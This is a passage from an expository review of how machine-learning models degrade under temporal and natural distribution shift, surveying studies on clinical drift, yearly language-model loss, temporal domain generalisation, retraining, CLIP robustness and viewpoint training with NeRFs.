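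By this standard, 98 of the tasks (9.7 per cent) had drifted, 62 of them in 2020. When Ji and colleagues instead looked for a drop in the old model's score from one year to the next, they found drops in 72 tasks. In 35 of these, the newer model was not clearly better, so the drop may have been noise. This simpler method also missed 61 of the 98 drifted tasks. One was predicting colonoscopies in 2020, where the 2019 model scored higher than it had in 2019 but well below a model trained on 2020 data.

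Drift was much more common in subgroups. In 93.0 per cent of the tasks, a search found some group of patients for whom the newer model was better. The definition of a group could include the outcome itself, so a hospital could not always pick out the affected patients beforehand.

Sometimes the records changed even though the patients had not. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function, and the database stored results from the two formulas as separate outcomes. A correct prediction of poor kidney function could therefore be counted as wrong because the laboratory had used the other formula. When Ji and colleagues merged the outcomes, the 2017 and 2018 models did equally well, with an AUC of about 0.91.

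*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and run unchanged on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC rose from 0.860 in the training years to 0.875, although a version retrained every six months reached 0.893. The unchanged model's average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A model can rank patients well and still get the total wrong, and hospitals need the total to plan their beds. Performance was worst between 2020 and 2022.

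The University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that gave alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began to give false warnings.

Not every clinical model declines this much. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found stable AUCs for models of kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals, with a standard deviation of at most half a point across years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) tested all its models on the same patients from 2018. Its model for deaths in intensive care had an AUC of 0.852 when trained on data from 2008 and 0.881 with data from 2013, but slightly less, 0.878, with data from 2017.

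*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024) found that the AUC of every model fell over time. The model that started with the best score had fallen behind another by March 2019, and a neural network declined fastest. This resembles the result on portraits, though the differences were small.

### Language models trained on one year at a time

Language models learn from web pages written over many years and mixed together. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that these models do worse on text written after their training data end. Later work found that the effective end date of a model's knowledge varies greatly between sources of text.

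In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) used three large collections of web text, which begin in 2013 and run to 2022, 2024 and 2025. They trained a new language model on each year of each collection, then tested each model on text from every year. Each model had 411 million parameters and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

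A language model's loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. Some years are harder to predict than others for any model, so Thomas and colleagues subtract the loss of the model trained on the test year:

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

$L(s,t)$ is the loss of a model trained on text from year $s$ and tested on text from year $t$. As before, the comparison is with a retrained model, but it uses loss instead of accuracy.

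The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. For the same two years, it was larger when a model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than when the years were swapped. A likely reason, which the study did not test, is that text from 2020 still discusses the events of 2014, but text from 2014 cannot discuss those of 2020. In practice, people train models on past data and use them on later data, which is the harder direction.

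Some of the drift comes from how people collected the text. All three collections changed more in 2017 than in any other year, because Common Crawl, the web archive behind them, widened its coverage that year and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the estimated share of machine-written text has also risen sharply in the two collections that cover this period.

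### Forecasting later scores from earlier ones

Thomas and colleagues also tested finished models on dated questions. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, did better on newer material in StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. They did worse on newer material in SCIDOCA, which tests whether a model can identify the paper a missing citation refers to, in papers from 2012 to 2025. Because accuracy varied with date, a single score for either benchmark depends on the mix of dates in it.

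In both cases, a model's score on one year's questions predicted its score on the next year's better than older scores did. To test how general this is, Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, and forecast each score from the earlier ones. The table gives the average forecast error in percentage points.

| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
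|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Exponential smoothing is an average that gives recent scores more weight, and Chronos-2 is a neural network trained to forecast all kinds of time series. Pooling all past questions into one score, the usual practice, did worst in both columns. For yearly scores, repeating the last one did almost as well as Chronos-2. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its makers keep updating, repeating the last monthly score did best, with an error of 8.5 points compared with 15.5 for the average of past scores.

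Forecasting how much accuracy will change does not make drift a foreseen variation, because the forecast provides no examples of the new data to train on. It also requires correct labels for recent data and depends on the past trend continuing. A 2019 forecast for a hospital model, for example, could not have accounted for the pandemic.

Forecasts that take dates into account can help with choosing between models. On a benchmark of classifying scientific papers, the average of past scores favoured Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, although a version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in 10 of them, because older years, when Llama had been ahead, still dominated the average. When a model was chosen each year, the forecasts that took dates into account roughly halved the number of times the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one.

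Forecasting that each model would repeat last month's score gave smaller errors than using the average of its past scores, but it picked the best model for the month less often. Much of the improvement came from reducing errors that all the models shared, and correcting those doesn't change which model ranks first. Chronos-2 improved both the forecasts and the choice of model.

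## Can training on the past prepare a model for the future?

Timestamped training data record how the world changed until the data end. If that change follows a pattern, a trainer could extend the pattern to prepare a model for future years. Several groups report that methods based on this idea improve on ordinary training. But in the broadest comparisons, no method consistently beat ordinary training or the most recently updated model, and the methods that did better depend on an assumption about how the change will continue.

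### What dates might add

Portraits sorted by year show how hairstyles and cameras were changing, which the same portraits unsorted do not. A trainer who could describe that change might be able to extend it past the last year of data. Time would then take the role of $\delta$ in $G(x, \delta)$, and drift would become a foreseen variation before anyone had seen the later portraits.

In temporal domain generalisation, as *FreKoo++* (2026) defines it, the trainer has datasets from dates $t_1 < \dots < t_T$, each drawn from its own distribution $P_t(X, Y)$. The trainer must produce a model that works at a later date without using any data from that date. In the simpler version, the target is the next period. In a continuous version, the gaps between dates can be uneven and the target can be any future date.

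*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether existing methods could do this on five dated collections: yearbook portraits (1930–2013), satellite images (2002–2017), hospital records (2008–2019), news headlines (2012–2018) and titles of scientific papers (2007–2022). The benchmark has six tasks, two of which use the hospital records. Yao and colleagues kept only collections in which the change was gradual and accuracy fell, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common drift is.

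Wild-Time tests models in two ways. In Eval-Fix, the main one, a model is trained on all data up to a split date and tested on all later data. For the portraits, the split date is the end of 1970. In Eval-Stream, the model is updated at each period and tested on the next few, which is closer to how organisations use models.

| Task | Ordinary training, same period | Ordinary training, later period | Best of 13 methods, later period |
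|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 (SWA) |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 (ordinary training) |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 (EWC) |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 (CORAL-T) |
| Topic of a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 (mixup) |
| Subject of a paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 (EWC) |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20 per cent, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15 per cent of the starting score. Even the lower figure is high for these collections, because the researchers tried several split dates for each one and kept the date with the largest drop.

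Ordinary training was one of the 13 methods. Four others came from continual learning, which trains a model on one period after another while preserving what it can from earlier ones. EWC, for example, discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier periods. Five were designed to find patterns that hold across different parts of the data. Two trained the model on images without labels before training it on the labels, and SWA averaged the parameters from several points in one training run.

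For three of the methods that looked for stable patterns, the researchers grouped the portraits by date into overlapping five-year windows and treated each window as a separate source. One of these methods, GroupDRO, concentrates on the source where the model does worst. The windows raised its accuracy on later portraits from 76.2 to 77.1 per cent, still below the 79.5 per cent of ordinary training.

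Five different methods came first on the six tasks, and a trainer could not have known beforehand which to pick. The differences between methods are also uncertain, because the scores from ordinary training varied across three runs by about 6 points on the portraits and 9 on deaths in hospital, more than the best method gained on either task. Yao and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently more robust to drift than ordinary training.

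### Averaging, shrinking and extrapolating

None of those 13 methods forecasts the model's future parameters. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) test that idea in *Temporal Generalization*. They update a model once per period, each time starting from the previous period's parameters, which produces a series $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_t$. From this series alone, with no access to old or future data, they try to compute parameters $\tilde\theta_{t+\delta}$ that will work $\delta$ periods later.

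One way is to average the past models, with equal weights or with more weight on recent ones:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Another is to shrink the latest model, multiplying every parameter by the same number:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \alpha\,\theta_t, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Extrapolation continues the most recent trend, where $\Delta t$ is the time between the two latest models and $\alpha$ sets how far to go:

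$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

Suppose one parameter was 1.0 last year and is 1.2 this year. Extrapolating the trend with $\alpha = 1$ gives 1.4 for next year. If the best value turns out to be 1.1, that prediction is off by 0.3, while keeping 1.2 is off by only 0.1. Averaging the two old values gives exactly 1.1, as does extrapolating with $\alpha = -0.5$, which moves back toward last year's value. If the best value turns out to be 1.4, extrapolating with $\alpha = 1$ is exactly right and averaging is the worst of the three. The trainer has to choose the rule and $\alpha$ before knowing which case will occur.

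Madaan and colleagues point out that earlier studies sometimes used future data to help choose such settings. They instead went back one period, found the $\alpha$ that would have worked best for the present, and used it for future periods.

Their tests covered predicting the text of news articles and summarising them, with monthly data from 2012 to 2016. For these they used two sizes of T5, a family of language models, with 70 million and 770 million parameters. They also used four of the Wild-Time tasks with smaller networks, and tested each model on the following 3 to 10 years. These are the average accuracies on the Wild-Time tasks:

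| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Latest model, shrunk | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary training on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |

No method consistently beat the latest model. Training on all past data scored half a point higher on satellite images, and EWC (not in this table) scored 0.2 points higher on portraits, but both differences are about the size of the variation between runs.

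Shrinking was the only method that consistently avoided making performance worse. On these four tasks, the best $\alpha$ was 1.0, which leaves the latest model unchanged. Shrinking helped a little on news summaries, where Madaan and colleagues multiplied the smaller T5's parameters by 0.957. Over two future years, average perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text, was 7.56 for the shrunken model, 7.58 for the latest one and 9.27 for extrapolation. The researchers suggest that parameters grow with each round of training, which makes the model overconfident about the present, and that shrinking undoes some of this.

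Extrapolation failed partly because a neural network's parameters don't have fixed meanings. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the parameters but not the network's answers. The parameters for two different years may therefore differ because of such swaps rather than any change in the world.

A test by Madaan and colleagues on artificial data supports this explanation. They generated the data from a linear rule whose coefficients followed a smooth curve over time. They could accurately extrapolate the coefficients of linear models fitted at each date, since only one set of coefficients fits the data best. The same extrapolation worked much less well for a small neural network trained on the same data.

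Starting each update from the previous model keeps consecutive lists close together, and every method did better this way than with models trained separately, but extrapolation still did not work. On news summaries, Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best $\alpha$ in hindsight. It changed from month to month and was often below 1 or negative.

### Why past data do not settle the question

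Madaan and colleagues attribute these results to a general limit, which they connect to the "no free lunch" theorem. Without an assumption about how the world changes, we can't infer the future from past data.

A small example makes the point. Take a classifier $f$ with two possible labels, and imagine two futures, A and B, that contain the same inputs with opposite labels. For each input, the classifier is right in exactly one of them, so

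$$\mathrm{acc}_A(f) + \mathrm{acc}_B(f) = 1.$$

A classifier that scores 90 per cent in future A scores 10 per cent in future B. The same past data could come before either future, so they give no reason to prefer a classifier that does well in A.

For portraits, future B is absurd, because the labels would have to change their meaning overnight. We rule it out based on what we know about portraits, since the data alone could not justify doing so. Even if we assume that labels keep their meaning, we don't know what hairstyles will look like in 2040, so forecasting them requires a further assumption.

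Such assumptions can hold for years and then fail. Yao and colleagues cite a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but by 2013 its estimates were double the true figure.

The theorem rules out a method that wins in every imaginable future, but a method could still win in most of the futures that actually occur. That depends on how regular real drift is, which only tests on real data can measure. The tests by Madaan and colleagues cover simple rules and models of up to 770 million parameters. They exclude methods that train a second network to predict the first one's parameters, because these need too many computing resources for large models.

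### Methods that assume smooth drift

More recent methods state their assumption openly. Liu, Miller and colleagues assume that neighbouring periods differ only moderately. Their method, described in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025), also averages past models, but it chooses the weights by forecasting:

1. Train a base model on all past periods together.
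2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the most recent to the earliest, while discouraging large changes. Each period yields an "expert".
3. Find the few directions in which the experts' parameters vary most, and record each expert's position along them.
4. Forecast the next position with a standard statistical method for time series.
5. Average the experts, with more weight on those closest to the forecast.

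If $d_i$ is the distance from expert $i$ to the forecast position and $d_{\max}$ the largest such distance, the weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{(d_{\max} - d_i)^r}{\sum_j (d_{\max} - d_j)^r},$$

where a larger $r$ concentrates the average on the nearest experts. All weights lie between 0 and 1, so the result never goes beyond the past models, and an error in the forecast can only favour the wrong experts. This makes the method much more cautious than extrapolation.

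| Average accuracy on later periods | Ordinary training | Averaging without dates (DiWA) | Averaging with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 88.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Satellite images | 59.8 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| Web photographs, 10 classes | 81.2 | 81.2 | 83.2 |
| Web photographs, 100 classes | 63.2 | 64.7 | 67.0 |
| Headlines | 71.5 | 71.5 | 72.1 |

Liu and colleagues' method beat ordinary training in every comparison. It also beat DiWA, which averages several models and ignores dates, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. DiWA clearly beat ordinary training on portraits, so most of the gain there came from averaging rather than the forecast. Another method, which trains the network to take the date as an input, did slightly better on portraits, with 96.4 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with those from *Wild-Time* because the data are split at different dates.

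Liu and colleagues' method needs the data from all past periods, or a stored sample of them, while Madaan and colleagues allowed only the saved models. This may be why averaging helped in the first study and hurt in the second. Liu and colleagues' experts all start from a model trained on every past period, but the older models in the second study were never trained on recent data.

In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) propose LoTiC to address the problem that parameters have no fixed meaning. LoTiC builds on LoRA, a common way to adapt a large model by training relatively few new parameters. LoRA keeps a large matrix of pretrained parameters fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. Many different pairs give the same product, since $BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $R$, so the pairs learned in different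 years may have little in common even when their products are similar.

LoTiC uses one $B$ and one $A$ for all periods and lets only a small square matrix between them change:

$$\Delta W(t) = B\,F_t\,A, \qquad F_t = \exp(tW).$$

Because $F_{t+1} = F_t \exp(W)$, the core $F_t$ is multiplied by the same matrix, $\exp(W)$, in each period. Once training has found $W$, repeating this multiplication gives the core for any future date. With a rank of 8, the core has 64 numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 if the large matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. A trend in 64 numbers is much easier to estimate from a handful of periods than a trend in 65,536.

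The equation works only if drift is regular enough for one repeated step to describe it. For less regular drift, Cai and colleagues can replace the equation with a small network that learns the path. They say the method suits coherent but not arbitrary change.

One of their tests is built to satisfy the assumption. Two crescents of points rotate by the same amount each period, and the model has to say which crescent a point belongs to. After 15 periods, LoTiC stayed over 97 per cent accurate on future periods, even with a model of 8 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues report that it also ranked first in nine of ten settings on real data, including portraits, headlines, paper titles and news articles. The methods it was compared with included training on only the most recent period.

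These results come from larger models and are better than the earlier evidence would suggest. The developers themselves obtained them, on datasets known for gradual change.

### Time vectors

Another group of methods looks like forecasting but uses data from the target period. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned T5 models on text from a single year or month. Subtracting the pretrained parameters gives what they call a time vector:

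$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Vectors from neighbouring years pointed in similar directions, and the less similar two vectors were, the worse a model from one year did on data from the other. In monthly data, a model also did relatively well on the same month of other years, a seasonal pattern that continuing the trend from one month to the next would miss.

Time vectors can fill gaps between two known dates. In one task, a model guesses the political affiliation behind a text. A model trained on the latest year had an F1 score of 0.697 on texts from the years between the earliest and the latest (F1 is a measure of accuracy that here counts each class equally). Averaging the vectors of the earliest and latest years raised the score to 0.777, while models trained on the same year as the test texts reached 0.834.

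To update a model to a later year, Nylund and colleagues use an analogy. Suppose someone has a model trained on labelled examples from year $j$ and wants one for year $k$, for which only unlabelled text exists. They train general language models on the unlabelled text of both years and add the difference between the two:

$$\tau_k \approx \alpha_1 \tau_j + \big(\alpha_2\,\tau_k^{\mathrm{LM}} - \alpha_3\,\tau_j^{\mathrm{LM}}\big).$$

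The difference represents how language changed between the two years, and $\tau_j$ represents the task. On news summaries and political affiliation, this method generally improved accuracy on later years, with larger gains for years further away. The smallest model did not improve on political affiliation.

The method uses text from year $k$, so it does not predict that year from the past. It is closer to the work of Robey and colleagues, who learned to model snow from two unmatched collections of images, one clear and one snowy. Having that year's text makes the drift partly foreseen, and the text is usually available long before anyone has labelled it.

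The reported gains also depend on choosing the three weights well. Nylund and colleagues tried all 324 combinations in a grid and reported the best result on the target year itself. A user without labels for that year couldn't choose the weights this way. Changing only $\alpha_1$, with no information about the later year, also improved many results, so part of the gain may be unrelated to time.

Averaging the vectors of all years into one model did worse than training a single model on all the data. On political affiliation, the plain average scored 0.608 over all years and a more selective average scored 0.720, while the model trained on all the data scored 0.785.

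### Retraining

The usual alternative to preparing a model for drift is to retrain it on labelled data from the new period. When Yao and colleagues mixed later data into the training set, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 78.1 per cent on later headlines and from 45.9 to 52.1 per cent on later paper titles. It rose on five of the six tasks and fell on hospital readmissions. The true gains may be smaller, because the description of the test suggests that some test examples were also in the training data.

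New data are scarce at first, so the trainer has to decide how to use the old data. Ji, Alaa and Sontag compared 16 ways of doing this in *Seq-to-Final* (2024). They built series of four periods from small photographs, changing the images or labels at each step. The last period had 4,000 labelled images out of 20,000. They also compared the methods on yearbook portraits grouped by decade. The table gives percentage accuracy on the last period, averaged over 12 network designs.

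| Series | New data only | Old and new pooled | Trained on old, then fine-tuned on new | Fine-tuned on each period in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images grow redder at each step | 55 | 65 | 67 | 66 |
| Rotation, then noise, then swapped labels | 54 | 19 | 61 | 61 |
| Portraits | 82 | 86 | 89 | 94 |

The series with swapped labels is a strong form of concept drift, in which a picture of a cat must suddenly be labelled "frog". Pooling did far worse here than ignoring the old data, because most of the labels in the pool were wrong for the new period. The old images were still useful as a starting point, because a network trained on them could already tell the classes apart and needed only to learn their new names. Updating the final layer first and then the rest worked best, at 64 per cent. A network trained on 20,000 images from the last period reached 66 per cent.

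Fine-tuning on the periods in order did well on portraits, but two methods in the same study that ignored the order reached 93 per cent. Ji, Alaa and Sontag conclude that learning from all the old data and then fine-tuning on the new is often a good strategy, and that the order of the periods added nothing. Madaan and colleagues' results fit the advice to adapt to recent data, since the model updated year by year beat the one trained on all past years together.

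How often to retrain depends on how fast accuracy falls and what retraining costs. Suppose that accuracy falls by $a$ points a month, that retraining costs as much as $c$ points of accuracy lost for a month, and that labels arrive $L$ months late. Someone who retrains every $n$ months then pays, per month,

$$a\Big(L + \frac{n}{2}\Big) + \frac{c}{n},$$

which is lowest at $n = \sqrt{2c/a}$. If $a$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 4, the best interval is 4 months. With labels 3 months late, the model also loses 1.5 points on average that no schedule can recover, because even a newly trained model is 3 months out of date.

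Real drift is seldom this steady. In the insurance study, fewer than a tenth of the prediction tasks had drifted, mostly in 2020. Yearly retraining would have helped little in most tasks and years, and in 2020 it would have come after the pandemic had changed the records. Retraining only when accuracy drops avoids unnecessary rounds, but the drop can't be measured until labels for the new cases arrive, and by then people have already used the model's wrong answers.

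## What has narrowed the gap on natural variations?

Retraining on data from a new period usually helps, but someone must first collect and label the data. When developers cannot wait for that, they have combined several known sources, gathered much broader collections of images, or rendered viewpoints missing from the photographs. Broader collections have produced the largest gains on new photographs. Rendering has produced large gains on new viewpoints, though mostly when the test images are also rendered.

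### Several known sources

Domain generalisation means training on several sources of data, called domains, to do well on a source that training left out. In one standard exercise, researchers train a classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. They hope that a pattern found in every training domain will also hold in the new one.

Ordinary training simply pools the domains. Many domain generalisation methods add a penalty for patterns that differ between them:

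$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e(f) + \lambda\,\Omega(f).$$

Here $R_e(f)$ is the average loss in domain $e$, $E$ is the number of domains, $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. In the CORAL method, the penalty grows when the averages and covariances of the network's features differ between domains. This encourages the network to produce similar features for painted and photographed animals.

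Someone has to choose $\lambda$ without data from the target domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for making such choices. The paper compared methods on seven datasets, giving each the same network and the same number of random settings to try. When the final settings were selected by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 66.6 per cent on the unseen domains. The best method, CORAL, reached 67.5, and several others did worse than ordinary training. Part of the progress reported earlier had come from comparing new methods with poorly tuned baselines.

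The idea may be hard to make work because there are too few training domains to rule out accidental patterns. Suppose a network could pick up 1,000 such patterns, and each has an even chance of pointing to the right answer in any one domain. After three domains, about $1000/2^3 = 125$ of them will have pointed to the right answer every time, and the network cannot distinguish these from the real patterns using the training data. Ten domains would leave about one, but most of the photograph datasets in the comparison have only three training domains.

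Later comparisons gave mostly similar results. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or animals photographed by new wildlife cameras. On this benchmark, methods such as CORAL generally did no better than ordinary training. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested 19 methods and found that pretraining and data augmentation often helped a good deal, but that the best method depended on the dataset and the shift.

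*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), a simple technique that averages a network's parameters over part of a single training run, raised the average score across five of the seven datasets to about 67 per cent, from about 64 with ordinary training. It does not use domain labels, so the gain does not come from comparing the source domains.

Recent methods start from much larger pretrained networks and score higher still. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues divided the test images by how well the pretrained network already matched each one with its class name. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method struggled on the others. Much of the newer progress therefore seems to come from the pretraining data.

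### Broader training data

The most striking gain on natural shifts came in 2021 with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared a large version of CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. CLIP had no further training on ImageNet's categories and labelled each image by choosing the best-matching class name. The two models had the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, so their accuracy on shifted images can be compared directly.

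| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet (varied poses and backgrounds) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

Even the smallest of these gains, 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, is far larger than the point or two that extra data brought on that test set in the 2020 tests. The last row exaggerates the difference because ResNet-101 closely resembles ResNet-50.

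CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so the comparison could not show which difference mattered. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, where they came from, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and CLIP's loss function, which rewards the network for matching each image with its own caption.

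Their main tool was a version of ImageNet with captions, which they made by recovering the text that people had originally posted with more than 450,000 of its photographs. CLIP trained on these pairs had the captions and the loss function but only ImageNet's photographs, and it was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. In the opposite experiment, networks trained on a collection of Flickr photographs without a language model had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on that collection. Fang and colleagues concluded that a more diverse set of images was the main cause, and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

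Adding data sources does not always improve robustness, however. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP on six collections of web data and found that none gave the best robustness under every shift. Mixing collections tended to produce a model less robust than one trained on the best collection alone.

As with the networks trained on Instagram images, it is unclear whether CLIP can handle unfamiliar images or was simply trained on similar ones. Two studies from one research group seem to reach conflicting conclusions.

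In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues measured how close each test image was to its nearest ImageNet training image. They then trained CLIP on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, after removing every image that was closer to a test image than that test image's nearest ImageNet match. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of CLIP's robustness.

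Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) sorted LAION by style and trained CLIP only on natural photographs. They found that a significant part of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on renditions in the training data, and called the apparent robustness an illusion.

The results differ because the studies removed different images. The 2023 collection no longer contained the nearest neighbours of the test images but still had many paintings and sketches, whereas the 2024 collection had almost none. Together, the results suggest that CLIP needs examples of a test image's style but not a near-copy of the image. Training on web data makes models partly familiar with many natural shifts before anyone has identified those shifts.

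Collecting and training on hundreds of millions of images is expensive, and the images cover only what people photograph and upload. Unusual viewpoints remain a weakness. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP, BLIP and similar models still did poorly on images rendered from viewpoints chosen to be difficult.

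### How fine-tuning loses robustness

A general model often needs further training for a particular task, and this can undo some of the benefit. When Radford and colleagues trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, but its average accuracy under the natural shifts fell slightly.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) traced a larger loss to the order of training. Fine-tuning usually starts with a good pretrained network and a random final layer. While that layer is still poor, training changes the rest of the network to compensate. The features change for images like those in the new data but much less for other images, so the final layer no longer fits the features of those other images.

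Across ten shifts, fine-tuning the whole network gave about 2 points more ordinary accuracy than training only the final layer, but about 7 points less accuracy under shift. Kumar and colleagues instead trained the final layer alone until it performed well, then fine-tuned the whole network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this gave about 10 points more accuracy under shift and about 1 point more ordinary accuracy.

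*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) offers a remedy that works after training has finished. It averages the parameters of the original model, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The two sets of parameters are comparable because they share a starting point, as with models updated year by year. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging them raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points under five natural shifts and by 1.6 points on ImageNet, with almost no extra computing. But both remedies mainly preserve the pretrained model's robustness, so the average will probably also fail on variations that the original model failed on.

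The problem persists in recent models, including the noise-trained versions of CLIP that Jia and colleagues tested. It also occurs in robot control, where trainers adapt broadly trained networks to a few demonstrations.

### Rendering the missing viewpoints

A trainer can produce viewpoints instead of relying on the training data to contain them. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) do this in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* with a method called VIAT. It applies worst-case training to the camera's position, so $\delta$ in $G(x,\delta)$ becomes a viewpoint. The viewpoint $v$ consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its shift.

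This requires a version of $G$ that can show an object from anywhere. VIAT builds one for each object from images taken on many sides, using a neural radiance field, or NeRF. A NeRF is a small neural network that receives a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$, which is high inside solid matter and zero in empty air. To find the colour of a pixel, a program follows the line of sight from the camera through that pixel and samples $M$ points along it:

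$$\hat{C} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} T_m\,\big(1 - e^{-\tau_m \delta_m}\big)\,c_m, \qquad T_m = e^{-\sum_{j<m} \tau_j \delta_j}.$$

Here $\delta_m$ is the distance between neighbouring samples, and $T_m$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of sample $m$. The exponentials are the same as in the formula for fog, but with a density that varies from place to place. If a line of sight passes through a thin red film that blocks 20 per cent of the light and then hits a white wall, the pixel is 20 per cent red and 80 per cent white. Training adjusts the network until its pixels match the real images, and the network can then render views between them.

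The problem of the two mugs with different backs also applies to a NeRF, which can show the red stripe only because its training images include the back.

With a NeRF for every training object, VIAT alternates between searching and training:

1. For each object, start with a probability distribution over viewpoints. VIAT uses a mixture of 15 bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, because the hard views of an object usually lie in several separate regions.
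2. Draw 100 viewpoints from the mixture, render them and record the classifier's loss on each. Move the mixture towards the viewpoints with high loss. Repeat this 50 times.
3. Draw viewpoints from the result, render them and train the classifier on these images mixed with ordinary photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. In each later pass through the data, update the mixture for only one object per class, with 10 repetitions, and train again.

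The objective is

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\,\ell\big(f_w(R_i(v)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda H(p_i)\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution for object $i$, $R_i(v)$ is its rendering from viewpoint $v$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without that term, the search could settle on a single bad viewpoint, and the classifier would learn little else. Hard views of one sofa are also usually hard for other sofas, so half the time VIAT borrows the viewpoints of another object in the class.

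### What viewpoint training achieved

Ruan and colleagues built a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects per class and kept the tenth for testing. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary photographs and on the hardest views the search found of the held-out objects.

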